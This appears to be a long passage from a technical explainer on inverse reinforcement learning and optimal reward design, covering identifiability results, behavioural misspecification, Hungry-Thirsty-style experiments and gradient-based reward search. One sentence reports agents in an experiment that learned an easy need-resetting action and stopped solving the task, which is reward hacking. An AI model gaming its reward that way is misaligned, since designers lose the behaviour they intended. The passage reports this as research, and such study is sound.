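| Anti-rational | Lowest return | −1 per step in B, 0 in A | Move to A and stay |
| Greedy | Highest immediate reward | 1 for "switch" in A and "stay" in B, otherwise 0 | Copy the demonstrator |
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere, or any other | Anything |

The greedy agent's reward is just its policy written as a table of numbers. Such agents can exist, because a designer searching for a reward to give a short-sighted agent might choose one much like this.

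Watching the demonstrator in a second environment does not solve this problem, although it helps when the behavioural model is correct. A rational agent with reward R and an anti-rational agent with reward −R behave identically in every environment and with every discount factor. If the two actions swapped effects, the observer could identify the greedy agent in the table because it would choose "switch" in A, which would now keep it there. But a greedy explanation would fit again if the reward could also depend on which environment the agent is in.

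An assistant that cannot tell these explanations apart may do a lot of harm. Suppose it starts in A and does not know whether the person it serves values B at 1 or −1 per step. If its plan earns x in the first case, it earns −x in the second. The best possible returns are 9 and 0, so its loss is 9 − x or x, and one of these must be at least 4.5. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version by Everitt and colleagues, which says that whatever an agent does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

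### Preferring simpler explanations

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of both. They then argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits also gives the policy, because a program can run the planner on the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
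2. A short program can turn the policy into the indifferent pair or the greedy pair, so these are at most slightly more complex than the policy.
3. The indifferent and greedy pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible, and at most slightly more complex than the true pair.
4. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward takes very little code, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one.

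In symbols, for any pair (p, R) that fits:

K(greedy pair) ≤ K(policy) + c₁ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of the short conversion programs.

These steps show that the wrong explanations are simple. To show that an observer who prefers simple explanations would choose them over the right one, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the right one to be noticeably more complex. They argue for this but do not prove it. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a seemingly stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would have to include the size of every such bias.

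The person's policy already reflects those biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that separating them from preferences still takes further information, because views about what counts as rational differ between cultures and individuals, and even the same person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. They add that nobody has found a simple rule for the separation, although people have studied human rationality for thousands of years.

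### Testing the argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The argument would fail in a language where the single symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward, and someone could invent such a language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which the conversions are short. This seems reasonable, since in most languages a greedy planner is a short loop that compares the rewards of the available actions.

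A bigger problem is that a "slightly" more complex explanation can be much less probable, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. Suppose the demonstrator is a chess program, and the shortest description of its play is a search procedure plus the goal of winning. The greedy explanation would have to contain both, plus instructions for turning the chosen moves into rewards. If those instructions took 20 bits, the true explanation would be about a million times more probable. The anti-rational explanation is harder to exclude because reversing two signs takes little code, and in a language with a built-in command for minimising, it might even be more probable than the true one.

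Simplicity might therefore work for some artificial agents, and the argument that it fails for people depends on the unproved step. The evidence for that step is strongest if one follows Armstrong and Mindermann in defining the right explanation as the one that matches human judgements about rationality. It is weaker if the brain has separate mechanisms for valuing outcomes and for planning, because people could then disagree about something that has a simple answer.

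Other definitions of simplicity do not clearly help. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy pair, which runs the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the penalty almost disappears if the planner can read the reward's program code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the greedy and indifferent pairs, but a mixture that is greedy in some states and indifferent in the rest could still meet the requirement.

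### Assumptions from outside the data

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which people did not learn from behaviour alone. They suggest that a few simple normative assumptions might be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data. For example, assuming that people usually do things that help them get what they want would rule out the anti-rational planner.

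An observer's assumptions about how people choose affect how it interprets manipulation. Suppose a person buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. An observer that assumes people are always rational would conclude that the person wanted the product. If it instead assumes that some situations impair people's judgement, it can allow that the person's preferences did not change. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but only the first would give an assistant a reason to show more of these advertisements.

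An observer might also look at how the demonstrator makes decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in with a very strong hand while he bets confidently. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he is ahead. If Alice were a program, its code would show whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, and whether it stayed in when it expected to win or to lose. But the observer would still have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and a brain has no such labels.

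### Learning a demonstrator's biases

If the observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks, the observer can learn how the demonstrator plans from behaviour in those tasks. The observer can then use the learned planner to infer rewards in other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested this approach and a version for observers who know none of the rewards but assume the demonstrator is close to optimal. Both versions assume the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks.

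They represented the planner with a neural network whose structure imitates the steps of a planning algorithm. When the rewards for some tasks were known, they trained the network to predict behaviour in those tasks, then kept it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in the remaining tasks. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

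The demonstrators were simulated agents in random 14-by-14 gridworlds with seven reward squares. One agent was optimal, and each of the others had one bias: naïve or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sighted planning, or too much or too little confidence that moves would succeed. Each agent also had a softmax version, making 12 demonstrators. The table shows the true reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

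| Method | Average of all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Softmax demonstrator | Naïve softmax demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Assume softmax | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Learn planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Learn both, no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
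| Exact planning algorithm, no learning | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But when Shah and colleagues dropped the starting assumption that the planner was near optimal, the inferred rewards became almost useless, even though this version predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions in new gridworlds with the walls moved, compared with 64% for the version that kept the assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem, in which a planner and a reward can together predict behaviour well even though the reward is wrong.

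Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their results support this for the six demonstrators without softmax noise, where the exact planning algorithm beat both learning methods. Across all 12 demonstrators, however, learning did better. The tests involved no real people, whose biases may differ between tasks.

A demonstrator's bias can even help an observer who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person near a hole can head for one of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

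### Separating preferences from mistaken beliefs

A person who plans well may still have false beliefs about what their actions do. In the two-state example, suppose the demonstrator dislikes B, with a reward of −1 per step there, and wrongly believes that the two actions have swapped effects. With β = 1, it chooses "switch" in A 71% of the time, expecting to remain there, and "stay" in B 71% of the time, expecting to leave. A demonstrator who likes B and has accurate beliefs behaves in exactly the same way. A demonstrator who learned from experience would soon notice the mistake.

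*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review of research on human decisions, reports that choices alone cannot determine preferences, beliefs and the discount factor together. In the two-state example, the policy provides two numbers, but the observer would need to infer nine: four rewards, the believed chance of success for each of the four combinations of state and action, and the discount factor.

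Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which lets them estimate those probabilities from data on what happened after each action. The review calls this a strong assumption. It makes any effect of a mistaken belief look like a preference.

Researchers can instead infer beliefs if they know the reward. In a 2025 study that the review describes, Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. They could reasonably assume a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

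The two-state example shows why both kinds of assumption are needed. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 chooses B 62% of the time from either state. If the observer knows that B gives 1 per step and that the demonstrator believes "stay" always works, the behaviour fits a belief that "switch" works only 10% of the time. If the demonstrator's beliefs were accurate, the same behaviour would imply that B gives only about 0.53 per step.

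Estimating preferences and planning biases together requires similar restrictions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that uses Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences along with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning or hyperbolic discounting. The method can identify which of the listed biases a person has, but it could mistake an unlisted bias for a preference.

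### Which errors are harmless?

An observer can sometimes use a wrong behavioural model and still infer a useful reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who has unlimited data and assumes a model f when the behaviour really comes from another model g. The observer may return any reward R′ that fits:

f(R′) = g(R)

They count the error as harmless if every such R′ ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward R. Under a weaker standard, R′ only needs the same optimal policies as R.

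If the observer assumes either softmax model, a wrong value of β passes the stronger test. For example, suppose the demonstrator in the two-state task has β = 2 and the observer assumes β = 1. The observer then infers a reward of 2 per step in B instead of 1, which changes the reward's scale but not the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that no other error passes this test.

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more error by the weaker standard. The observer infers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For example, a demonstrator might choose B 90% of the time from A but only 60% of the time from B. No single β makes this behaviour fit the true reward, but the observer would still infer that the best plan is to move to B and stay there.

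An observer who assumes optimal behaviour has no such protection, because they treat everything the demonstrator does as optimal, including occasional mistakes. Skalse and Abate prove that this assumption is not robust to any error, even by the weaker standard.

### Small errors with large effects

Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so an observer may easily assume the wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a very wrong reward. They measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one with a STARC distance, scaled so that rewards that rank policies in opposite orders are 1 apart and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, the observer cannot guarantee a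 distance below 0.5.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example has γ = 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.89. One reward that fits the behaviour is 1.01 per step in B, which is almost correct. Potential shaping with γ = 0.89, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 100 gives another:

| State | Action | Reward that fits with γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 |
| A | switch | 89 |
| B | stay | −9.99 |
| B | switch | −98.99 |

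An agent with γ = 0.9 that optimised this reward would stay in A, where its return is 0. Moving to B and staying there would give a return of 89 − 0.9 × 99.9, or about −0.9. The shaping terms would have cancelled if every step ending in B gave 1 more reward, making the reward 90 for moving there and −8.99 for staying. That missing 1 is the potential multiplied by the difference between the discount factors, so even a tiny difference can cause a serious mistake if the potential is large enough.

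Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. In Skalse and Abate's example, the demonstrator moves around a slippery grid, where trying to go right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each outcome, and another could give −1 for going right and 2 for each diagonal, so trying to go right has an expected reward of 1 under both. An observer who wrongly believes that every move goes where the agent intends would calculate a reward of 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

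Even with the right discount factor and transition probabilities, a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. With β = 1, the demonstrator chooses B 50.2% of the time if each step in B gives a reward of 0.01, and 49.8% of the time if it gives −0.01. Excluding tiny rewards would not prevent this, because potential shaping can make the rewards large while the real preference remains tiny.

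These results cover the worst case, like the earlier ones about new environments. The misleading reward in the table has entries close to 100, while a reward of 1.01 fits equally well. An observer who could safely assume that the reward depends only on the state would find the second reward and make an error of about 1%. Skalse and Abate note that such restrictions can remove the counterexamples, but that they help only if the true reward satisfies them.

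Experiments suggest that better behavioural models are still worth having. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that tests in *Human irrationality* confirmed that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also showed that these errors shrink as the models become more accurate.

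## Why might the best reward for an agent differ from its designer's goal?

An agent's behaviour depends on how it chooses as well as on its reward, so an observer who misjudges how it chooses may infer the wrong reward. For the same reason, an agent that chooses badly may behave badly even when its reward is exactly what the designer wants. In the optimal reward problem, the designer can give the agent a different reward.

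### The formal problem

In Sorg's formula, each reward function R has an expected score:

J(R) = E( U(h) ), where h is the history that results when G(R) acts in M

As before, U is the designer's objective, M is the environment and G(R) is the agent running on reward R. Changing R changes how likely the agent is to take each action but leaves the rest of the agent, such as its learning rule or planning depth, the same. The best reward, R_best, is the member of the search set ℛ with the highest J.

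Let R_O be the designer's objective, written as a reward function. If ℛ contains R_O, then

J(R_best) = max over R in ℛ of J(R) ≥ J(R_O)

because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value of any member. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works, so it holds even if the agent discounts future rewards and the designer does not. But it applies only to the true best reward. In practice a designer estimates J from a limited number of runs, and the reward with the highest estimate may just have been lucky.

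In the two-state task, an agent that starts in A and plans only one step ahead picks actions at random under the designer's reward. It scores 4.5 by the designer's discounted return. The greedy reward from the earlier example, which gives 1 for "switch" in A and "stay" in B and 0 otherwise, raises its score to 9. The set of candidate rewards has to include one like this. If every candidate depended only on the current state, the two actions would always tie, and no candidate would score more than 4.5.

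### Rewarding a means to an end

Singh and colleagues first demonstrated the idea in a task called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent lives in a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water is in another, and their locations change only between lifetimes. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking stops its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning on each step. The agent cannot eat while thirsty. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking raises fitness only by allowing the agent to eat.

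The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of every action value and adjusts it after each step. It usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Each candidate reward assigned a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 candidates over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and judged each one at the learning and exploration rates that suited it best. This was the winner:

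| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent's reward is 0.04 lower when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a thirst penalty like this, but only a narrow range of penalties helped, and 0.04 worked best. Some other reward functions kept the agent from being thirsty far more of the time, but they made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat enough. The higher reward for eating while thirsty probably matters little, since the agent is almost always hungry.

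An agent rewarded only for eating would eventually learn to drink too, because Q-learning converges on an optimal policy. But it would have to drink, cross the grid and eat before it received any sign that drinking was useful. With the penalty, it receives that sign as soon as it drinks.

The small negative rewards for hunger also help in another way. A reward that was positive for eating and exactly 0 otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that the negative rewards encourage exploration. The agent's estimates start close to 0, so a slightly negative reward for hunger makes actions it has already tried look worse than those it has not. Adding a constant to the reward would not change how an optimal agent behaves, but it may change the behaviour of an agent that is still learning.

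In a companion experiment, Boxes, food is inside two boxes. When the agent opens one, it has one step to eat the food before it escapes. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. The best reward gave −0.05 for most hungry states but −0.01 when a box was half open, so the agent practised opening boxes while they were empty. When food appeared, it could exploit the boxes immediately, while an agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that they contained food.

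In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues compare this behaviour to play. Psychologists call an activity intrinsically motivated if an animal does it for its own sake, as monkeys do when they work for hours on mechanical puzzles. Singh and colleagues argue that evolution could have made such activities rewarding because they tend to be useful later, and that they differ from activities such as eating only in how directly they are linked to reproduction.

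### Reversing the designer's ranking

In Hungry-Thirsty, the best reward adds a subgoal to the designer's objective. Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment shows that the best reward can also rank outcomes in the opposite order from the designer.

The agent again moves around a 6-by-6 grid with barriers. One corner has an endless supply of worms and another an endless supply of fish. The agent can eat worms, or carry one worm at a time to the other corner and use it to catch a fish. A worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish 1.0. The designer adds up these scores over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Sorg ran the experiment with horizons from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000.

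Eating worms is easy to learn, because the agent only has to find the right corner and stay there. To fish, it must fetch a worm, carry it past the barriers without eating it, catch the fish and go back for another worm. The Q-learning agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn this. In the same time, an agent that ate a worm on every step would collect 480 points.

For each horizon, Sorg searched for the rewards for eating a fish, eating a worm and doing neither that gave the designer the highest score. He compared them with the designer's own reward plus whichever constant between −1 and 1 worked best at that horizon.

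The switch from worms to fish came at a horizon of 26,000 steps with the best reward and 40,000 with the designer's own reward. The best reward scored higher at every horizon, but only slightly up to 25,000 steps. From 40,000 steps onwards, its lead was roughly constant at 450 points.

| Horizon (steps) | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish | What the agent eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Small and positive | None | Worms |
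| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Large and positive | Large and negative | Worms |
| 26,000 or more | Large and negative | Large and positive | Fish |

At middle horizons, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit from it. A penalty for eating fish stops it from spending its lifetime learning a skill it will barely use. At longer horizons, a penalty for eating worms stops it from eating its bait.

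The switching point also depends on how the agent explores. If it takes a random action on 10% of steps, and one of its six actions is "eat", it has a 1.7% chance per step of eating the worm it is carrying. Over a ten-step trip, it would lose about 15% of its worms. If it acted randomly on half its steps, it would lose about 58%. Sorg found that the more randomly the agent acted, the longer the horizon had to be before fishing became worthwhile.

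A reward can therefore be good for an agent even if it ranks outcomes very differently from the agent's designer. Distances such as EPIC and STARC would place the middle reward in the table far from the designer's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a related measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward's ranking of behaviour with a domain expert's, and tests it on people choosing rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. Such measures assess whether a reward expresses the goal, not how well a particular agent will learn from it.

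Conversely, a reward can rank everything correctly but be poor for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models. One reward model ranked all responses correctly but gave them very similar rewards, and it produced worse results than less accurate ones. The training method pushes the language model towards responses with above-average rewards, so progress is slow when all the rewards are close together.

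### Compensating for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a separate reward helps because agents are bounded, and that the right reward depends on the kind of limit. The new reward can help even if the agent fails to maximise it, as long as the agent's imperfect attempt produces good behaviour. This matters because, as Sorg points out, an agent that is bad at maximising the designer's reward will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too.

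Sorg and colleagues tested the claim on an agent with limited planning depth. The agent is a bird that eats worms in a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird always sees where the worm is, but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, every action looks equally good to the bird, and it wanders at random.

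The designer's reward is 1 for each worm. Sorg and colleagues let the search add a multiple of

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. This bonus is 0 for an action the bird has only just taken and close to 1 for one it has not taken for a long time. When no worm is within planning range, the bonus makes the bird search systematically.

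Sorg and colleagues found the best reward for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so its reward makes no difference. At depth 8 or more it can plan a route to the worm from anywhere, so the designer's reward is optimal. At the depths in between, the best reward helped considerably, and at some of them the bird did at least as well as one that had the designer's reward and planned two steps further ahead.

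The two-state task shows the same pattern on a smaller scale:

| Planning depth | Score with the designer's reward | Score with the best reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 2 or more | 9 | 9 |

An agent that looks two steps ahead can see that moving to B pays on the following step, so it no longer needs help.

### When the benefit disappears

The benefit disappears both for agents without limitations and for agents too limited for any reward to help. In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, a learning agent had to swing up a two-part robot arm. A bonus for the height of the arm's tip helped at every setting except the one where the agent represented the arm's position too coarsely to use the bonus.

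At the other extreme, a designer who could build any agent could build one that already follows the best possible policy for the designer's objective, and no change of reward could improve on that. The closer designers can get to such an agent, the less they gain from searching for a separate reward.

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about human desires. Singh and colleagues quote their argument that if people fully understood how the world works, a desire to have as many descendants as possible would serve evolution better than desires for food and sex. Without that understanding, desires for these intermediate things are useful. Samuelson and Swinkels also discuss the fear of snakes, which often persists when people know that a particular snake is harmless. As Sorg explains their reasoning, people are not perfect at telling snakes apart, and someone who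 has to learn from experience which ones are dangerous may die.

### Agents with a faulty model

Planning further ahead does not help an agent whose model is wrong. Suppose an agent in the two-state task can plan as far ahead as it likes but wrongly believes that each of the two actions has the other's effect, and never corrects this belief. With the designer's reward, it chooses "stay" in A because it expects to move to B, so it remains in A forever and scores 0, which is worse than acting at random.

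With the opposite reward, 1 for each step in A and 0 for each step in B, the agent tries to avoid B but heads there, like the earlier demonstrator who disliked B and had the same false belief. This agent always takes the action it thinks best, so it moves to B and stays there, scoring 9, the highest possible. The best reward for this agent is the reverse of what its designer wants, because the reversed reward and the false belief cancel out.

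A designer who knew about the swapped beliefs would correct them, but some faulty models are harder to repair. In Sorg and colleagues' Dark Room experiment, the direct route between two feeding places passes through a room. The agent's sensor cannot distinguish two positions in this room, so the agent's model treats them as one place. With the designer's reward, the agent keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

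The search could add a reward or penalty for visiting places where the agent's predictions had recently been wrong, and a bonus for actions it had rarely tried. The best reward combined a large penalty for visiting those places with a small bonus for rarely tried actions.

| Reward | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 4.4 |
| Designer's reward | 13.8 |
| Best reward | 89.5 |
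| Best possible without entering the room | 90.3 |

The agent learned to avoid the room and take the long way round. Its model was no more accurate than before, but the agent no longer went where the model failed.

### Changing the agent or the environment

Sorg and colleagues then moved the Dark Room reward to a different environment, where a fan blew the agent away from the worm in a way its model could not represent. With this reward, the agent ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 33.5 for the designer's reward and 80.6 for a reward found specifically for that environment. The reward may have transferred so well because its penalty for wrong predictions addresses a weakness the agent has in any environment. Sorg and colleagues call the result preliminary, and designed both environments to expose the same kind of weakness.

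The reward is less likely to transfer to a different agent. If someone corrected the agent's swapped beliefs in the two-state task, the reversed reward would keep the agent in state A and its score would fall from 9 to 0.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, looked for this problem in a modified version of Hungry-Thirsty with 5,196 candidate rewards. They varied the discount factor, the learning rate and the learning algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across settings, and some rewards that did well in one setting did badly in another.

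The researchers also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the task. They judged that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward, meaning that it suited their own algorithm and settings but would do worse than another reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings. And 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy did not perform the task.

In the optimal reward problem, only the actual agent's behaviour counts, so a reward with the wrong optimal policy is not necessarily a mistake. It becomes a mistake if someone later improves the agent or gives it longer to learn. Booth and colleagues add that researchers often use the same reward to compare algorithms, which is unfair if they tuned the reward for one of them.

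A reward with the right optimal policy can also fail. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents had a hand-designed reward for satisfying simulated needs and could take an easy action that reset those needs. Solving the task was optimal under this reward, but the agents learned to use this action and stopped solving the task.

### Why shaping may not be enough

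Potential shaping seems like a safe compromise because it can give a limited agent more guidance without changing which policies are optimal, so a better agent could later use the same reward. If an agent's only limit is planning depth, shaping is all the designer needs.

To see why, add up the shaped rewards along a path of H steps. The intermediate terms cancel as before, which leaves:

shaped return = original return + γᴴΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

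The only useful effect is therefore a bonus for the state where the agent's plan ends. Sorg, Singh and Lewis show in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that this is equivalent to a common technique in game-playing programs, which look a few moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. If Φ is the true optimal value of each state, the bonus is exactly the future return that the plan leaves out. In the two-state task, even the rough potential from the earlier example, 0 for A and 5 for B, makes the one-step planner behave optimally.

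Shaping cannot help the agent whose beliefs are swapped. This agent plans without a depth limit, so if the shaping terms depend on the states it expects to enter, they cancel along every path it imagines. The agent still prefers the same actions and scores 0, whatever potential the designer chooses. The reversed reward works because it changes which policy the agent considers optimal.

In a similar example from Singh and colleagues, the bird this time cannot see the worm until it reaches it, and its model does not record which corridors it has already checked. With the designer's reward, the bird got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while random movement found about 61. With a large bonus for actions it had not taken recently, it ate about 409. The bird needs to keep exploring for its whole life, and a change to the reward that leaves its optimal plan the same cannot make it do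 that.

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for a Q-learning agent, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of the action values. Learning gradually overwrites these estimates. Singh and colleagues note that in the version of Boxes with no food at first, a shaping reward for opening boxes would help only if its influence lasted until the food arrived.

Shaping is also less flexible than an unrestricted reward when a planner makes mistakes in the middle of a path. In the two-state task, the paths A → A → B and A → B → B have the same start, end and length, so shaping with any potential Φ adds the same amount to both, 0.81Φ(B) − Φ(A). An ordinary bonus of 1 for "switch" in A would add 0.9 to the first path and 1 to the second. Sorg and colleagues use a similar pair of paths to prove that unrestricted rewards can express preferences that no shaping reward can. The proof does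 not show that this extra freedom is useful, because that depends on the agent.

They expected it to be useful for planners that rely on random simulation. One of these, UCT, simulates many possible futures and averages their returns. Its early simulations include poor moves, which distort the averages, and these errors can occur anywhere along a path. In small mazes with pits, UCT agents with unrestricted rewards reached near-optimal behaviour at every planning depth Sorg tested. Agents with shaping rewards did worse when the depth rose from 5 to 15, because more errors could occur before the end of the path.

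Sorg repeated the comparison in the board game Othello, against an opponent that planned to the same depth but was rewarded only for the game's result. Both kinds of reward used a score based on the pieces on the board's 64 squares. After every move, the shaping reward was the change in this score, while the unrestricted reward was the score itself. At a depth of 2 moves, the unrestricted reward had no advantage. At 16 it beat every shaping reward, and at 32 the best rewards of the two kinds were statistically indistinguishable. Sorg suspects that, with only 100 simulations per move, the errors at a depth of 32 were too large for either kind of reward to correct.

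## How is a space of reward functions searched?

The formula for the best reward gives no direct way to compute it, because the score J(R) depends on how the agent behaves with R. A designer normally has to train or run the agent with each candidate, often several times because results vary. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares recent search methods, ran 93 searches for rewards that make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Each search trained 40 policies, and the searches took about 2,200 hours of GPU time in total, or roughly a day each. Most search methods are therefore designed to learn more from each run, so that they need fewer runs.

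### Grids and genetic programming

The simplest method is to try every candidate on a grid. Singh and colleagues could do this in Hungry-Thirsty because each candidate had only four entries. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of entries. If the reward also depended on which of the 36 squares the agent is in, it would have 144 entries, and allowing only two values for each would give about 2 × 10⁴³ candidates.

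*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the grid with genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs, scores each one, and builds the next generation from the best. Each of Niekum's programs computed a reward from variables such as hunger and thirst, and its score was the fitness of agents that learned with that reward.

In Hungry-Thirsty, the best evolved reward beat the best one from the grid because its values were not restricted to grid points. When Niekum also gave the programs the agent's position, the search lagged for about ten generations and then found a slightly better reward. Adding two or four variables of random numbers barely slowed the search, which suggests that it learned to ignore them. These were early results in one small task. The method also still has to run agents with every program it considers.

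### Following the gradient

Grid search and genetic programming treat the agent as a black box. A designer who knows how the agent turns rewards into actions can instead calculate which small change to the reward would improve its behaviour. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) does this for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and then choose actions with a softmax policy. The method, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), improves the reward while the agent is using it.

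Let the agent's reward be R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features and θ the weights to be found. Let π be the agent's softmax policy. After each action, PGRD makes two updates:

z ← κz + ∇ log π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α( r z − λθ )

∇ is the slope with respect to θ, and r is the designer's reward for the step, not the agent's. The trace z records which changes to θ would have made the agent's recent actions more likely, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older actions fade from it. When the designer's reward is high, θ moves in the direction of z, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat its recent actions. The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and the λ term stops the weights from growing without limit.

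For a softmax policy with inverse temperature β, the slope is:

∇ log π(a | s) = β · ( ∇Q_d(s, a) − Σ π(b | s) ∇Q_d(s, b) ), summing over all actions b

Q_d is the action value that the agent computes by planning d steps beyond the current reward. Its slope follows a recursion:

∇Q₀(s, a) = ∇R(s, a)

∇Q_d(s, a) = ∇R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(s′, b*), summing over next states s′

T is the agent's model of the environment, which may be wrong, and b* is the action the agent plans to take in s′. The recursion has the same form as planning, so the agent can compute both together. Researchers had already used this gradient in IRL.

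In the two-state example, suppose the agent considers only the immediate reward, so d = 0. It uses the designer's reward plus a bonus θ, initially 0, for choosing "switch" in A. Let β = 1, κ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.

1. In A, both actions have a probability of 50%. The agent happens to switch. The slope is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so z = 0.5. The designer's reward is 0, so θ does not change.
2. In B, the bonus has no effect on the agent's choice, so z fades to 0.45. The designer's reward is 1, and θ rises to 0.045. Suppose the agent stays.
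3. On the next step in B, z fades to 0.405, and θ rises to about 0.086.

The next time it is in A, the agent will switch with a probability of 52%.

With d = 1 and a positive bonus, raising θ by 1 raises the value of switching in A by 1. It also raises the value of staying in A by 0.9, because the agent could switch one step later, and the value of leaving B by 0.9, because the agent could then collect the bonus on its way back. The recursion includes these side effects, so PGRD can take them into account.

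Sorg and colleagues prove that, with a fixed model and suitably shrinking learning rates, the weights settle at a point that is typically a local optimum. They also prove that a wrong model need not limit what the agent can eventually do, provided that the reward has a separate entry for every state and action. A designer could pick any action values C that produce the desired behaviour and set

R(s, a) = C(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max over b of C(s′, b), summing over next states s′

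An agent that plans without a depth limit would then compute exactly the values C, whatever its model T.

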